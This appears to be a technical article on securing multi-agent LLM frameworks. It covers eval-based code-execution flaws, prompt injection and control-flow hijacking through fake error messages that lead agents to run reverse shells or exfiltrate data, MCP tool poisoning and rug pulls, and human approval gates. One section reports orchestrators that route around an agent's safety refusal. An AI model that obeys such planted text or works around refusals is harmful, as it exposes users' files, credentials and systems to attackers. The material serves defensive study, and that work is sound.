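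The maintainers had anticipated this and added three protections. The store accepted only a single `lambda` expression, rejected it if it contained a name on a blocklist of dangerous names, and ran it without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three with a valid `lambda` expression that used dangerous names missing from the blocklist. They didn't need the built-in functions, because Python code can start from an ordinary value, find its type, and work through related classes until it reaches one that loads other modules.

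The repair relies mainly on allowlists. An expression may now contain only certain constructs, such as comparisons and arithmetic, may call only approved functions, and may refer to only one variable, the record under examination. This is much stronger for the same reason that an allowlist of shell commands is stronger than a blocklist. For a search by city, it would be simpler not to generate code at all:

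```python
matches = [hotel for hotel in hotels if hotel.city == city]
```

Here the city remains a value whatever characters it contains, and L'Aquila works too.

GitHub's *GHSA-XJW9-4GW8-4RQX* (2026) advises anyone who can't upgrade not to use the in-memory store in production. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.9 out of 10, a score that mostly reflects how much damage an attack could do. It rates exploitation as unlikely and recorded no attacks when it came out in March.

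#### A calculator that ran Python

AutoGen's tutorial calculator takes two whole numbers and one of four operators, so schema validation can reject everything else. PraisonAI published an example with a `calculate` tool that takes one string, `expression`, and passes it to `eval`. Schema validation gives this tool almost no protection, because any Python expression is a valid string.

The example was a server for A2A, a protocol through which agents on different machines exchange messages. It listened on all of the machine's network connections and required no access token, so it failed the sender check too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-47391, reports a test in which the agent received a request, sent without credentials, to pass a particular expression to `calculate`. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did so, and the expression created a file on the server.

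The request was labeled a security test and included an instruction to copy the expression exactly, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a more suspicious request. But an attacker could use the same wording. On a server without a token, a stranger could also read other people's prompts and cancel their tasks. When the tester configured a token, the server rejected task-listing requests that didn't include it.

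PraisonAI also listed dangerous tools by name, but `calculate` wasn't on the list. A function's name is a poor guide to its risk, especially when developers choose names to describe the tool's purpose to a model. OSV recommends replacing `eval` with a parser that accepts only arithmetic, and preventing the server from starting on a public address without a token.

#### Evaluation in AG2 Classic's own code

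A framework can expose a developer to the risks of `eval` even if none of the developer's tools use it. Aikido (2025), a security company, found this problem in AG2 Classic. The function `_object_to_tool_call` received lists that sometimes contained strings where it needed dictionaries, and it converted each string by evaluating it as Python. Any code in the string would have run during the conversion.

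AG2 Classic's normal dispatch code parses arguments as JSON and doesn't have this flaw. The risk depended on whether untrusted text could reach the conversion function, and Aikido gives no example of an application where it did. The function could easily have avoided the flaw by using Python's `ast.literal_eval`, which turns text into dictionaries, lists, strings and numbers without running functions.

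#### Langroid's expression filters

Langroid's `TableChatAgent` answers questions about a table of data. Its model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and the agent evaluates the expression. The maintainers have had to repair this design three times.

OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes the original flaw, from May 2025, which let an attacker who could influence the expression insert other code. In response, Langroid added a filter against the most common attacks and put warnings in its documentation.

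GitHub's *GHSA-X34R-63HX-W57F* (February 2026) described two flaws in that filter. The filter left some of Python's internal attributes available, and one of its checks returned `False` for invalid input instead of raising an error. Only an error would have stopped the expression, so the code could run even after the check had detected a problem.

Averlon's *CVE-2026-54769* describes a third flaw, which affected agents with `full_eval` turned on. Langroid tried to restrict the expression by giving it an empty set of local variables, but Python automatically supplies its built-in functions through the global variables, which Langroid hadn't restricted. Removing the built-in functions would not be enough, since Semantic Kernel had done that and Microsoft's researchers still got around the restriction.

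These filters are hard to get right because Python offers many ways to reach the same function. A developer who needs free-form expressions should treat the tool as one that runs arbitrary code and put it in a sandbox. Many applications don't need free-form expressions. A sales dashboard, for example, could offer a tool that averages one column for each value of another, with both column names chosen from a fixed list. Users would lose some flexibility, but schema validation could then reject any call that names a column outside the list.

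### Affected and fixed versions

| Framework | Flaw | Affected | Fixed in | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, .NET | CVE-2026-25592 | Before 1.71.0 | 1.71.0 | GitHub |
| Semantic Kernel, Python | CVE-2026-25592 | Before 1.39.3 | 1.39.3 | GitHub |
| Semantic Kernel, Python | CVE-2026-26030 | Before 1.39.4 | 1.39.4 | GitHub |
| Spring AI | CVE-2026-59318 | 1.0 releases before 1.0.10, 1.1 releases before 1.1.9, and 2.0.0 | 1.0.10, 1.1.9, 2.0.0.1, 2.0.1 | Spring |
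| PraisonAI | CVE-2026-44339 | Up to 4.6.36 (`praisonaiagents` up to 1.6.36) | 4.6.37 (`praisonaiagents` 1.6.37) | GitHub |
| PraisonAI | CVE-2026-47391 | Before 4.6.40 | 4.6.40 | OSV |
| Langroid | CVE-2025-46724 | Before 0.53.15 | 0.53.15 | OSV |
| Langroid | CVE-2026-25481 | Up to 0.59.31 | 0.59.32 | GitHub |
| Langroid | CVE-2026-54769 | Before 0.65.2 | 0.65.2 | Averlon |
| Langroid | CVE-2026-54771 | Before 0.65.3 | 0.65.3 | OSV |
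| AG2 Classic | AIKIDO-2025-10505 | 0.3.2–0.9.6 | 0.9.7 | Aikido |
| AutoGen Studio | AutoJack | Development builds before commit b047730 | Commit b047730 | Microsoft |

Upgrading doesn't solve the problem for everyone. PraisonAI's calculator was in an example, so a team that copied the code into its own project still has `eval` there after installing 4.6.40. For Spring AI, only 2.0.1 is free, and the other three fixed versions require a paid support contract.

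The text of Semantic Kernel's advisory for CVE-2026-25592 covers only .NET, but its list of affected packages includes the Python one, probably because of the upload helper. Python users who install 1.39.4 get both repairs. Aikido lists AG2 Classic's flaw under the package name `autogen`, so teams that installed the framework as `ag2` should also check their version.

Microsoft wrote that AutoGen Studio's vulnerable connection never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-releases from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found it in both. An ordinary installation gets version 0.4.2.2, which doesn't have the connection, so few people are likely to have been exposed. But in June those few had no repaired package to install and had to get the code from GitHub.

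### An executor that makes all four checks

The following pseudocode puts the checks in one place, through which every call has to pass:

```python
def run_call(call, request):
    tool = REVIEWED_TOOLS.get(call.name)
    if tool is None:                          # 1. meant to be a tool?
        raise Refused("unknown tool")

    if call.name not in request.offered:      # 2. offered this time?
        raise Refused("tool not offered")

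    if call.source not in tool.sources:       # 3. right kind of sender,
        raise Refused("wrong source")
    if not request.user.may_use(tool):        #    acting for the right user?
        raise Refused("user lacks permission")

    args = tool.schema.parse_json(call.arguments)   # 4. right shape,
    tool.check(args, request.user)                  #    and safe to use?

    return tool.function(args, request.user)
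```

The application fills in `request` and `call.source` and never copies them from a message. If a lookup fails, the call ends and the executor doesn't search anywhere else. Each failed check raises an error, which avoids Langroid's mistake of returning `False` to code that continued anyway. The surrounding program should log the real reason for a refusal but give the model the same short message whenever one of the first three checks fails, so that an attacker can't learn from the errors which tools exist.

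The last check has to be different for each tool. For refunds it could be:

```python
def check_refund(args, user):
    order = orders.get(args.order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != user.id:
        raise Refused("not this customer's order")
    if not 0 < args.amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise Refused("amount out of range")
```

Subtracting `order.refunded` prevents a customer from claiming the same £50 twice, but only if the calls run one after the other. AutoGen 0.2's asynchronous executor may run them concurrently, so two refunds could both pass the check before either changes the record. The refund function should lock the order, repeat this check, and release the lock only after recording the payment.

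## Hostile text in tool results and tool descriptions

An executor can make all four checks and still carry out an attacker's request. The checks cover the function, the list of tools on offer, the sender and the arguments, but not why the model wrote the call. After reading a hostile web page, a model may write a call that passes all four. In a team of agents, one agent may read the page and another act on it, and the attack can succeed even though every component works as its developer intended.

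### The confused deputy

The agent in the AutoJack attack was a confused deputy, because a web page with no authority of its own used the agent's authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an Android phone. An app without permission to read the phone's location can get the location through the settings app, which has permission. Android's permission check works correctly, but it applies to the settings app and not to the app behind the request.

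They then produced the same problem in a version of AutoGen that runs on AIOS, a platform that treats agents like apps. In their example, a home has a smart lock agent that can call a tool named `UnlockDoor`. The user installs a web search agent from a third-party repository. This agent has only a search tool, but its author has hidden an instruction in its system prompt, which the user can't see. The attack goes as follows:

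1. The user asks for an ordinary web search.
2. Because of the hidden instruction, the search agent's model first writes a message asking for help to unlock the front door.
3. AutoGen broadcasts the message to all the agents.
4. The lock agent's model reads the message and writes a call to `UnlockDoor`, which opens the door.

This call would pass all four checks. `UnlockDoor` is a real tool, the application offered it to the lock agent, the lock agent's own model wrote the call, and the arguments are valid. The homeowner is signed in and has permission to open the door. Withholding `UnlockDoor` from the search agent achieved very little, because the search agent could still message an agent that had it.

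The attack doesn't require a malicious agent. Ji and colleagues also made it work by planting text in content that a benign search agent retrieved. They reproduced it on standard AutoGen and on a version of MetaGPT in which agents message one another directly, so turning off broadcasts wouldn't be enough to prevent it. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would work.

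### How data becomes an instruction

Text that an agent retrieves from a database as data can become an instruction when the agent passes it on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example built with GPT-5.2. A user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted a line in the applicant database with an instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

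The system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each used CaMeL, a defence in which the model that plans an agent's actions never reads tool results. CaMeL worked for the first two agents, whose plans were the same with or without the planted line. The orchestrator then included the summary, with the planted line, in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted line as part of the task and planned an extra email to the outside address.

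Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Every agent followed its own rules, but no rule required the agents to pass on the fact that part of the message had come from a database.

Models may also be more willing to act on requests from other agents than on requests from other sources. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) reports that all 18 models tested would run a harmful command when another agent asked, including models that had refused the same command from a user or a retrieved document.

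An intermediate agent can also make hostile text harder to recognise by rewording it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator one agent that queried an employee database and another that sent email. The attacker could put text in the database's public table but had no access to its private table, which contained social security numbers. When an employee with full access asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent might read the planted text, fetch the private numbers and ask the orchestrator to email them out. Access control couldn't prevent this, because the query ran on behalf of an employee who was allowed to see the numbers.

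With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, none of the attacks on this system succeeded. When Naik and colleagues kept Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator but used the weaker GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, an attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions, depending on the database and the type of attack. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording. Developers often save money by using a strong model to coordinate weaker ones, and this result is a good reason to be careful about which model reads outside text.

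Even a low attack success rate can be serious when people use a system often. If one in every 500 questions led to a leak, a company whose 100 employees each asked one question a day could expect a leak within about five days.

### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and control-flow hijacking

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish attacks on several agents from two better-known kinds of attack.

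| Attack | Who supplies the hostile text | Where the text enters | What the attacker tries to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | The user's own request | What one model is willing to produce |
| Prompt injection against one agent | An outsider | Material that the agent reads | That agent's behaviour |
| Control-flow hijacking | An outsider | Material that any agent in the system reads | Which agent or tool acts next, and with what instructions |

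The user is the attacker in jailbreaking but the victim in the other two, where they may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

Control-flow hijacking is better understood as prompt injection aimed at the coordination between agents, since both start with planted text that a model then acts on, although Triedman and colleagues present them as separate. Agents constantly report that a file wouldn't open, a page has moved or a task is complete. Triedman and colleagues call these reports metadata, as opposed to the content the user asked for. An orchestrator has to act on them to recover from ordinary errors. An attacker who can imitate such a report can therefore influence the next step without giving any agent an obviously harmful order.

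A developer who tests the file agent alone might correctly find that it never does anything worse than return a file's contents. But that test wouldn't show what the orchestrator does with the contents.

### A false error report

The simplest attack in the paper uses a text file, which might have arrived as an email attachment. The user asks the system to show the file's contents.

1. The orchestrator asks the file agent to read the file.
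2. The file begins with text that imitates an error message. It claims that the reader lacks permission and that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. The rest of the file is a malicious program.
3. The file agent returns this text.
4. The orchestrator treats the text as a report of a failed step and tells the code agent to run the file.
5. The program opens a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can enter commands.

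The file agent, which can't run programs, did its job by returning the file's contents. The orchestrator tried another approach after an apparent error, which is one of the main reasons to have an orchestrator. The code agent ran a file on the orchestrator's instructions. The fault is in the system's design, which lets the orchestrator treat a file's contents as a report about the file.

The same trick can appear in other tools' results. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes a weather tool that returns a false error message telling the model to verify its identity with an administrative tool.

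A framework could make fake errors less convincing by keeping a tool's status separate from its output, as AutoGen's newer interface does with its `is_error` field. If a file opened normally but its text claimed that it couldn't be opened, `is_error` would be false, and an orchestrator that relied only on that field to detect failures would have no error to fix. An attacker could still invent some other reason to run the file.

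### The 2025 experiment

Triedman and colleagues tested their attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. With AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One uses a model that keeps a written record of tasks, Selector uses a model without that record, and round robin follows a fixed order. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models didn't work with CrewAI.

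In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, which directed the agents to download a file. For AutoGen and MetaGPT, the file contained a false error report and a malicious program. For CrewAI, the page directed the agents to run the downloaded program. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three error templates, which were a Python error, a WordPress error and a general "access denied" message. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 trials for each model with each orchestrator. The program was a short, undisguised reverse shell. For safety, they modified the code agent to record the attempt and stop.

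| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

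The paper's headline result, that a malicious page led to code execution in 45% to 64% of trials, comes from the table's last column. Most of the averages in that column don't match the other figures in the table. The simple means for AutoGen are about 67%, 70% and 77%, which match the averages printed for a different attack that used a local file. The local-file results average 58%, 64% and 58%. The two sets of AutoGen averages have probably been swapped, in which case malicious web pages were more effective against AutoGen than the headline result indicates. MetaGPT's printed average is also a few points below the simple mean.

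The round robin results show that the attack doesn't depend on misleading a model that chooses the next speaker, so fixing the order doesn't prevent it. Planted text couldn't change who spoke next, but the code agent still read the earlier messages on its turn and acted on them. "Control-flow hijacking" therefore isn't quite the right name for this case.

#### Comparisons with other requests

In the first of three sets of comparison trials, the systems opened a harmless local file 96% to 100% of the time and a harmless web page 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In some configurations, the attack was therefore nearly as reliable as the ordinary task. Magentic-One with Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the malicious program slightly more often than it successfully read a harmless page.

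In the second set, the user directly asked the system to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused in 72% of trials and never ran the code, but GPT-4o systems ran it in 58% to 90% of trials under the web page attack. The safety training behind these refusals did little to prevent the same action when it looked like a way to finish an innocent task. GPT-4o mini refused 86% of direct requests and ran the code in 6% of trials. When asked directly, the two Gemini models never refused, and ran the code in 37% and 41% of trials.

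The third set used three prompt injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in no more than 1% of trials wherever the paper gives a result. Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking exploits a new weakness, but this comparison is less convincing than the one with direct requests, because three templates are a small sample and the researchers had written the false error reports with these systems in mind. A more determined effort at ordinary prompt injection might have succeeded more often.

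#### Screenshots and stolen data

The attack succeeded less often when a single web page contained both the false error and the program, averaging 19% to 22% on AutoGen. The success rate was higher, at 27% to 36%, when the page showed the attack text only as a screenshot, which a filter that searches the page's text for suspicious instructions would miss.

A container doesn't protect private data that the agents inside it can read. Triedman and colleagues gave CrewAI access to stored information about a user and planted instructions in a web page or local file. The planted instructions were to assemble a profile with details such as the user's name and social security number, download a script and use it to send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o as the orchestrator, the attack worked in 18% to 27% of trials from a web page and 37% to 65% from a local file. With GPT-4o mini, the rates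 were 3% to 18% and 23% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the attack worked more often with GPT-4o because it was better at carrying out a long series of steps.

### When one agent refuses

In several trials, an agent recognised the danger and the system ran the program anyway.

- In an AutoGen trial, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote a reverse shell of its own, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code executor ran it.
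- In a CrewAI trial, the orchestrator's reasoning noted that running the file might be unsafe, so the system created a harmless dummy file and read that instead. Since the dummy wasn't what the user had asked for, the system returned to the original file and ran it.
- In other CrewAI trials, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

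These failures all occur because a refusal is just another message in a conversation between agents. An orchestrator that is good at working around failures may treat "I won't do this" like "the page didn't load" and look for another agent or method. Developers should therefore write code that stops the task when an agent refuses on safety grounds, instead of letting the orchestrator's model decide how to respond.

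In one AutoGen trial, the user chose a file that contained no hostile text. After describing that file, the agents explored the rest of the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it. Limiting the file agent to the requested file would have prevented this.

### Results on newer models

Newer models resist many planted instructions much better than the four older models in the 2025 experiment. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the single-agent AgentDojo benchmark by dividing its tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks with no added defence. GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions in 36.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none.

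The improvement is real, but these figures probably overstate it. The attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapted to the model might succeed where these failed. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised features of a security test, and refusing that often would also reduce the number of attacks it carried out.

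In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) got very different results from Magentic-One. They wrote 14 tasks in which something goes wrong partway through, such as a broken document reader or a website that limits requests, so the orchestrator has to change its plan. They paired these with 14 attacker goals and ran 820 attack trials per model. With no added defence, the attacker achieved the goal in 65% of trials with gpt-5.6-sol, 52% with gpt-5.6-terra and 50% with deepseek-v4-pro.

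Some of the goals were mild, such as getting the orchestrator to give a job to a different agent, but others were more serious. With gpt-5.6-sol, the system ran a script that sent the user's files to an outside address in 83% of the relevant trials, ran one that encrypted the files and deleted the originals in 84%, and deleted database collections in 100%.

Mallick and colleagues gave the attacker more power than Triedman and colleagues did in the 2025 experiment, so their study isn't a direct replication. One of their agents was malicious and added the hostile instruction to every reply, whereas Triedman and colleagues used honest agents that read a hostile file or page. The *Kaer* results are therefore most relevant to teams that include a third-party agent, like the search agent in the smart lock example. They also show what could happen if planted text took over one agent completely.

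*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 hostile texts that people had planted on GitHub and tested them on five models, each running as a single agent with simulated tools. The small, fast gpt-5.6-luna followed eight of them, and the other four models followed none. One of those four was gpt-5.6-terra, but it led to a successful attack in about half of the trials in *Kaer*.

Part of the gap must come from the quality of the attacks, since texts found on GitHub are likely to be cruder than ones researchers write for a benchmark. The GitHub study also tested only one response from each model, so it measured only the first step of longer attacks. But the form of the text probably matters too. The GitHub texts came from outside, in material where attacks might be expected. In *Kaer*, the hostile text arrived in a team member's report, often presented as a necessary step in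 the user's own task. *LivePI* (2026) provides similar evidence. Text planted in a group chat worked against all five models in the benchmark, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that these attacks succeed partly because of how agents handle chat messages.

### Does dividing the work make attacks easier?

Unlike those studies, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same attack. The comparison uses CrewAI and keeps the model, tools and user's task the same. In one attack, the user asks for help buying a product and tells the system to look online for a fix if anything goes wrong. The shop's checkout page returns an error, and a forum post written by the attacker recommends downloading the user's session data and uploading it to a "validation" site. Session data includes the tokens that keep a user logged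 in, so the attacker could use it to take over the account.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded against one agent | Attacks that succeeded against a team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Each percentage comes from only 36 trials, so the nine-point difference for GPT-5.4 could be chance. The difference for Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be chance, and Malla and Siby attribute it to lost context. In the team, the file agent downloaded the session data and returned control to the research agent. When the research agent later told it to upload the file, the file agent no longer had the information that the file contained login tokens, which a single agent would still have had in its history.

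GPT-5.2 resisted attacks better in a team than alone, but in most of the failed attacks on GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. The same mistake would also stop the team from completing legitimate tasks.

In a third of the trials, Malla and Siby added security warnings to the agents' instructions. With a single agent, the warnings reduced the attack's success rate to zero for three of the four models, largely because the agents stopped visiting the hostile post. In teams, the warnings reduced it to zero only for Sonnet 4.6. CrewAI's reasoning mode, which makes an agent write a plan before it acts, did not reliably protect against the attack. In some trials, the agent's plan included the attacker's fix as a genuine requirement of the system.

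They also designed an attack that requires a team of agents. A fake review site asks the visiting agent for its role and instructs it to have a second agent complete the registration. The second agent then reaches another hostile site, which instructs it to hand a task back to the first. CrewAI treats each handover as a tool call that stays open until the other agent answers, so the circular request leaves a call unanswered and crashes the program. This worked in 83% of trials with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never worked with Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user about the suspicious registration. The attack steals only the name of an agent's role, but it shows that a website can change the order in which agents act without requesting anything dangerous.

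A team of agents is therefore not always easier to attack than one agent, and the choice of model often matters more. But a model that resists attacks well as a single agent may not do so in a team.

### Hostile descriptions from MCP servers

A tool from a third-party MCP server can influence a model before anyone calls it. The server supplies the tool's schema and the application passes it to the model, so third-party text can appear alongside the developer's instructions.

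Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs drew attention to this danger in 2025 and called it a tool poisoning attack. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark based on real MCP servers, distinguishes it from attacks through a tool's results. Hostile results affect the model after a tool has run, but a hostile description affects it while it is still deciding what to do, so a filter that examines only results would miss the description.

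*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes four such attacks, of increasing sophistication, for testing the applications that connect to MCP servers. The tests used an ordinary file-reading server and a hostile one. In the first attack, the hostile tool's description claimed that the tool would work only if the model first read the user's MCP settings and a file in the folder where SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, keeps its keys. The tool had a hidden parameter for passing on what the model read.

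If the attack works, the honest file server is the confused deputy. It receives a valid request from an application that has permission to use it and returns the file. Putting the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the hostile server doesn't read the file. It only needs to supply a description and receive the arguments of a call.

A tool can also be dangerous without a hostile description. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looks for sets of public MCP tools that an attacker could chain together: one to bring in outside text, one to collect private data and one to send that data out. Its scanner, MCP-SEC, gathers tool descriptions from public servers, identifies tools with the relevant abilities and then runs them to confirm what they can do, since a description may be wrong. The tools it finds may all be legitimate and useful, so the scan measures opportunities for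 attack rather than actual attacks.

#### Are descriptions a better place to hide instructions?

Tool descriptions are attractive to attackers because a hostile description is present in every conversation in which the application offers the tool, while a hostile web page has an effect only when an agent opens it. However, *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that success rates fell steeply when attackers moved existing prompt injection texts from tool results to tool descriptions. Attackers therefore have to write text specifically for descriptions, and *MCP-ITP* presents a system that automates this.

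Someone reviewing a tool may not notice hostile text in it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to hide such text, including invisible zero-width characters and letters that look like other letters. An application may also send the model text that its interface doesn't show. Reviewers should therefore read the exact schema the model receives, with invisible characters made visible. The catalogue also warns about descriptions that call a tool "preferred" or "more secure" to make the model choose it over a legitimate alternative. Such descriptions are harder to police because honest developers also want models to choose their tools.

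#### Descriptions that change and names that match

Approving a description protects the user only while the description stays the same. A server could offer a harmless description during review and a hostile one a week later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) proposes a way to verify tool definitions that would address both rug pulls and impostor tools.

Even without a new standard, an application can save a copy of each approved schema and refuse to use a tool whose schema has changed. An automated test that compares only tool names would miss a rug pull that leaves the name unchanged. Comparing the whole schema still can't detect when the server's owner changes only the code behind a tool.

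An attacker can also copy a trusted tool. *ETDI* gives the example of a user who wants SecureDocs Scanner, a document scanner from a company called TrustedSoft. An attacker sets up another server with a tool of the same name, copies the description and argument types, and lists TrustedSoft as the provider. The user or the model then has to choose between two entries that look identical. In the standard MCP procedure, the server supplies all of these details itself, so they can't establish who runs it.

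Duplicate tool names can send a call to the wrong server even if the model chooses the right tool. If a framework let a later MCP tool replace an earlier one of the same name, as AutoGen 0.2 does with functions, calls for the trusted scanner would go to whichever server connected last. Developers can avoid this by adding a different prefix to each server's tools, so that the executor looks up `office_scan` on one server and `vendor_scan` on another. The prefix has to come from the application's settings, because an impostor could copy one that came from the server.

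A prefix determines which server receives a call, but it doesn't stop a server from including instructions about other tools in its descriptions. If the description of `vendor_scan` includes an instruction to read a private file first, the model still receives that text alongside the schema for the file reader. An application that handles private files can reduce this risk by leaving third-party tools out of any request that includes the file reader, provided the executor also rejects calls to tools that weren't in the request.

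## Human approval of individual calls

An approval gate holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. It can stop a call that passes every automatic check, such as a refund within the limits that no customer asked for. For this to work, the software has to run exactly the call the person approved, and only once, and the person has to notice when a call is dangerous. Frameworks have become much better at the software part since AutoGen 0.2, but the evidence on whether people notice dangerous calls is discouraging.

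### Approving a tool, a call or a plan

Suppose a customer service agent proposes a call to `issue_refund` that would refund £50 on an order. A person who approves the call allows only that refund. Approving the tool allows every later call to it, whatever the order or amount. Approving a plan, such as "refund the delivery charge on all late orders", allows a series of calls that the agent hasn't written yet.

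Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026), a tutorial for a ready-made agent built on Agent Framework, has an example in which the agent asks to buy ten Microsoft shares. The user can approve this call, always approve the tool with any arguments, always approve it with these exact arguments, or deny the call. The exact-arguments option would let the agent buy ten more shares repeatedly without further approval, so it suits calls that are harmless to repeat, such as reading the same file. Both kinds of standing approval last for the session and remain in effect if the user exports the session and imports it later.

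Some systems, including the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user sees far fewer prompts, but the agent chooses the arguments after the plan is approved and may read hostile text in between. Approving the plan for late orders does not prevent a £5,000 refund unless code checks each call against the plan.

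### Input modes in AutoGen 0.2

AutoGen 0.2 sets human approval per agent, not per tool. An agent's `human_input_mode` determines when it asks a person for input before replying.

| Mode | When the agent asks for input | What happens to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| `ALWAYS` | Before every reply | It waits for the person |
| `TERMINATE` | When it receives a termination message or reaches its limit on automatic replies | It normally runs without a prompt |
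| `NEVER` | Never | It runs without a prompt |

`UserProxyAgent` uses `ALWAYS` by default, and the more general `ConversableAgent` uses `TERMINATE`. Under `TERMINATE`, the tools have already run by the time the assistant sends its termination message, so human input at that point cannot prevent those calls.

Even `ALWAYS` is a poor approval gate, because pressing Enter without typing anything makes the executor run the call. The user in AG2's airline example bought ticket 6841 this way. An empty reply should reject the call, since it is the easiest reply to give by accident.

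The mode also applies to everything the agent does. An executor that has both the weekday function and a refund function prompts before running either. If one message contains five refund calls, pressing Enter once runs all five. In a group chat, a developer could reduce the number of prompts by giving the risky tools to a separate executor and using `ALWAYS` only there.

### Approval requests in Agent Framework

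Agent Framework attaches the approval requirement to the function:

```python
@tool(approval_mode="always_require")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    ...
```

Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes what happens when the model calls such a function:

1. The agent ends its run without running the function. Its result includes a request containing the function's name and arguments.
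2. The application shows the request to a person.
3. The application turns the person's answer into an approval response and passes it to the agent in a new run.
4. If the person approved, the framework runs the function and the model continues from the result.

*Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* explains that if the model writes several calls in one turn, each gets its own approval request and ID, so a person can approve one refund and refuse another. The run that follows may produce further requests, so the application has to keep checking until none remain.

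Ending the run is better than keeping a connection open while somebody decides whether to approve a call. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that an open connection uses memory the whole time, that network equipment may close it for being idle, and that a software update may shut down the server holding it. However, ending the run requires the application to store the call and match it with an answer that could arrive hours later.

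#### Matching the answer to the call

Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI* shows how this matching can go wrong. AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces. In the tutorial, the server sends the client an approval ID, a function name and the arguments, and the client returns the ID with the user's decision. The server then rebuilds the function call from the conversation the client sent back. Unless another part of the framework compares this copy with the original, a modified client could ask the user about a £50 refund and return an approval for £5,000. The server should take only the ID and the decision from the client, and run its own stored copy of the call.

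Microsoft has been tightening the link between approvals and the calls they cover. According to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.23.0 for .NET enforced the binding between responses and requests more consistently, and version 1.26.0 rejected duplicate request IDs. Python version 1.26.0, released on 13 November, binds approvals to stored calls.

#### Deciding which tools need approval

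Human approval offers no protection when the framework lets a tool run without it. `FoundryToolbox`, which connects an agent to a collection of tools in Microsoft's Foundry service, can skip approval for tools labelled as read-only. According to Microsoft's *agent-framework-foundry-hosting 1.0.0b261112* (2026), it relies on the label without checking what the tool does. A tool with no approval settings also runs without approval. Developers can override both behaviours with `always_require`, which would be a sensible starting point for any tool they haven't reviewed.

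### Standing approvals, silence and delegation

AG2's *Approval Required* describes `approval_required()`, middleware in AG2 1.0 that shows a prompt with the tool's name and arguments before a call runs. Typing `y` runs the call, and typing `always` also approves later calls to the same tool in that agent's conversation. Any other reply, including an empty one, refuses the call.

An "always" answer applies to one implementation, which AG2 identifies by the Python function itself or by the MCP server and the server's name for the tool. If a user answers "always" for the flights agent's `cancel` tool, a hotel tool also called `cancel` still needs approval. The rule doesn't protect against a rug pull that leaves the name unchanged.

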